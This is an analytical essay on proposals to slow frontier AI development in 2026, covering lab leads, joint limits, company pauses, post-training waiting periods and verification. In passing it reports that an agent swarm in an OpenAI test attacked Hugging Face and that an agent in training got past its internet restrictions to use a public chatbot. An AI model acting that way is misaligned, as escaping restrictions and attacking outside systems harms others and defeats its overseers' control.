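The claim that time late in AI development is worth more can support slowing down as well as racing. If a month during the takeoff is so valuable, companies should want to slow down once the takeoff begins, so that they get more of those months. In 2023, Altman, Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, suggested that the world might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

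Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their safety to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

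If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have gained time when it was of little use and might have left a larger overhang for later. But the same reasoning could justify putting off a pause at every stage, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point, the newer models will also be too dangerous to study safely.

How a limit ends matters as much as when it begins. A limit that rises gradually can prevent a jump even if companies have many unused chips, but only while it holds, and governments can change course abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the United States restricted foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Those restrictions covered access, not development, but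 if a limit on training ended as suddenly, companies could use the whole overhang at once.

### Spending a lead

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. If it is L months ahead and works at a fraction s of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. For example, a leader that is four months ahead and works at half speed is caught after 4/0.5 = 8 months, during which it does four months' work and its rival does eight.

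| Lead | Time until the rival catches up, at 75% speed | At half speed | At a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 28 weeks | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |

The leader can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before it falls behind, so a company that wants an extra year for safety work needs to be a year ahead. Once the lead is gone, slowing down further doesn't delay the frontier, because someone else is setting it.

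A joint limit removes this problem among the labs that join. If every lab works at half speed, the leader stays ahead, and a rival that was four months behind needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. The limit can last until someone outside the agreement catches up. If only American labs joined, they could slow down until they had used up their lead over Chinese labs, which would be about seven months. If Chinese labs joined too, no current competitor would be left outside the agreement to limit the slowdown.

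According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that America's lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. He has put that lead at six to 12 months at most, less than the one or two years he would like. His plan therefore seems to need either China's agreement or some way of slowing China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese labs benefit from following American labs closely, because they can distill their models, copy their methods, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind the US.

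Part of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese labs make up half of that lead through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American labs gave up half their computing power, their lead would shrink from 6.5 months to just over three, assuming distillation still saved Chinese labs 6.5 months.

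American labs could instead keep developing models and release them six months later. Chinese labs would then have older models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. The delay wouldn't slow development at the frontier, but it would make the change more sudden for everyone outside the labs, who would see six months of progress only after it had happened.

The estimate also depends on how well companies can prevent distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, China will get less help from American progress even without an American slowdown, so a slowdown would do less to slow China.

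### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not demand that a slowdown begin. It eventually gathered 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

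By early September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his essay on September 12. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet.

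He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

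Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and promised to admit evaluators too. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, also supported the essay, according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis had already proposed an organisation to test frontier models across the industry, Siegler notes.

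Other leaders were less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg had implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, and Microsoft had led an open letter defending open-source AI a few days before the July statement, according to The AI Daily Brief. More open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

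President Trump rejected a slowdown because he didn't want America to lose its lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Each assumed that a slowdown would help the other country, and they can't both be right about the same agreement. But they may have had different agreements in mind, since Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating.

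After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither has agreed to limit how fast it develops AI.

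Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work.

| Announced | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
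| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

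The August entries come from Axios's reporting and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay didn't follow any incident. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a lot of data, so delaying it postpones every later stage.

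Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to move more than 100 others. But smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for about six months. At the time, it was a small company with no chatbot on the market. By 2026 it was one of the leaders, so its delay that year was more likely to affect the frontier.

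### A speed limit for the takeoff

Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on more capable ones, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the rule to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

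A waiting period directly affects recursive self-improvement, unlike a pause before the takeoff. Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the previous model did, and a lab can use the old model during the wait. The table shows how long the research for the next model would take.

| Waiting period | If research takes 120 days without a wait | If research takes 30 days without a wait |
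|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 127 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 165 days | 60 days |

The rule slows fast research more. A 60-day wait makes the slower research take a quarter longer, but makes the faster research take twice as long. In the fast case, extending the wait to 90 days adds no further delay, because the lab can finish the work with the old model in 60 days. The lab would always be using AI one generation behind its best.

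Anthropic's current rule, a 14-day wait, is much weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that AI will need six more generations once full recursive self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks to a process he thinks people need to stop altogether. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months.

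### Did the frontier slow down?

In August, Siegler thought the frontier looked almost paused, although the companies had no formal agreement to pause. A few weeks later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was still improving its models unusually quickly in October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

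New releases are poor evidence of the pauses' effect, because companies had trained many of those models before the pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay affects a model that was due later, so it can't have changed public scores yet.

Even the delay's full effect would be hard to see. Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which is about 3 points in six weeks and 1 point in a two-week pause. Both differences are within the error of the public scores, and another company can set the record while Anthropic waits. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay can hurt Anthropic's position without making much difference to the frontier.

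### Would a slowdown favour the leaders?

Critics of Amodei's proposals doubt that a leading company should help write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A joint limit imposed then could preserve Anthropic's lead.

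Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19 and announced its six-week delay 11 days later. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do much harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier labs would suit companies that can afford large legal teams, and worries that the plan relies on a single regulator that nobody controls. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller ones could keep catching up until they reached the same limits. That would erode the leaders' advantage, but a newcomer would have to pay for testing and audits just as it became a serious competitor.

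An agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly could also break competition law. Amodei therefore wants governments to allow narrow exceptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* The limits would be necessary because companies could also use meetings about safety to protect their prices.

### Would it favour China?

Anthropic considers computing power the democracies' main advantage over China and wants to protect it with export controls. Amodei would combine a slowdown with stricter controls on chips and on China's use of foreign data centres. A longer lead would give American labs more time for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is already larger than Amodei suggests and that China is not a strong reason to reject precautions.

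The controls may also make an agreement with China less likely. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger. He would start from the harm both sides want to avoid. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a small lead in AI would turn into military domination. If a small lead wouldn't do that, America could give up more of its lead with less risk.

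### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A company or country that cheats gains whatever time the others give up. If the others work at half speed, a cheater working at full speed gains one month for every two that pass. To keep that gain below one month, inspectors would have to detect cheating within two months, or within one month if the others had stopped completely. A mild limit is therefore easier to enforce than a strict one, but during a fast takeoff even a one-month gain could matter a great deal.

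OpenAI faced this uncertainty when it paused in September. It accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman propose shared standards and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They would raise the limits as safety techniques improve.

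A limit also needs a measurement that every lab can trust. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and labs would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI gives its older GPT-4 a score of about 0.91 and its latest models less than 0.8, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Perplexity as usually defined is never below 1, so OpenAI must be using a related measure or a different scale.

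Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A lab could formally stay within the limit while making its models much more capable in later training.

Computing power is easier to count, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre. But better software would weaken any fixed limit on it. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a lab could reach that capability with a ninth of the chips. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the data centres they needed to inspect would become smaller and more numerous.

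Embedded evaluators could see what chip counts don't show, including unreleased models and how a company uses AI in its research. Mowshowitz finds that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies can also stop evaluators from publishing some of their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR.

China and the United States would find it even harder to exchange inspectors. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a United Nations process based on arms control, which has had to work between governments that didn't trust each other. But arms inspectors could often count missiles without learning how to build them, while someone who watches a company train its best model may learn exactly what a rival needs to copy it.
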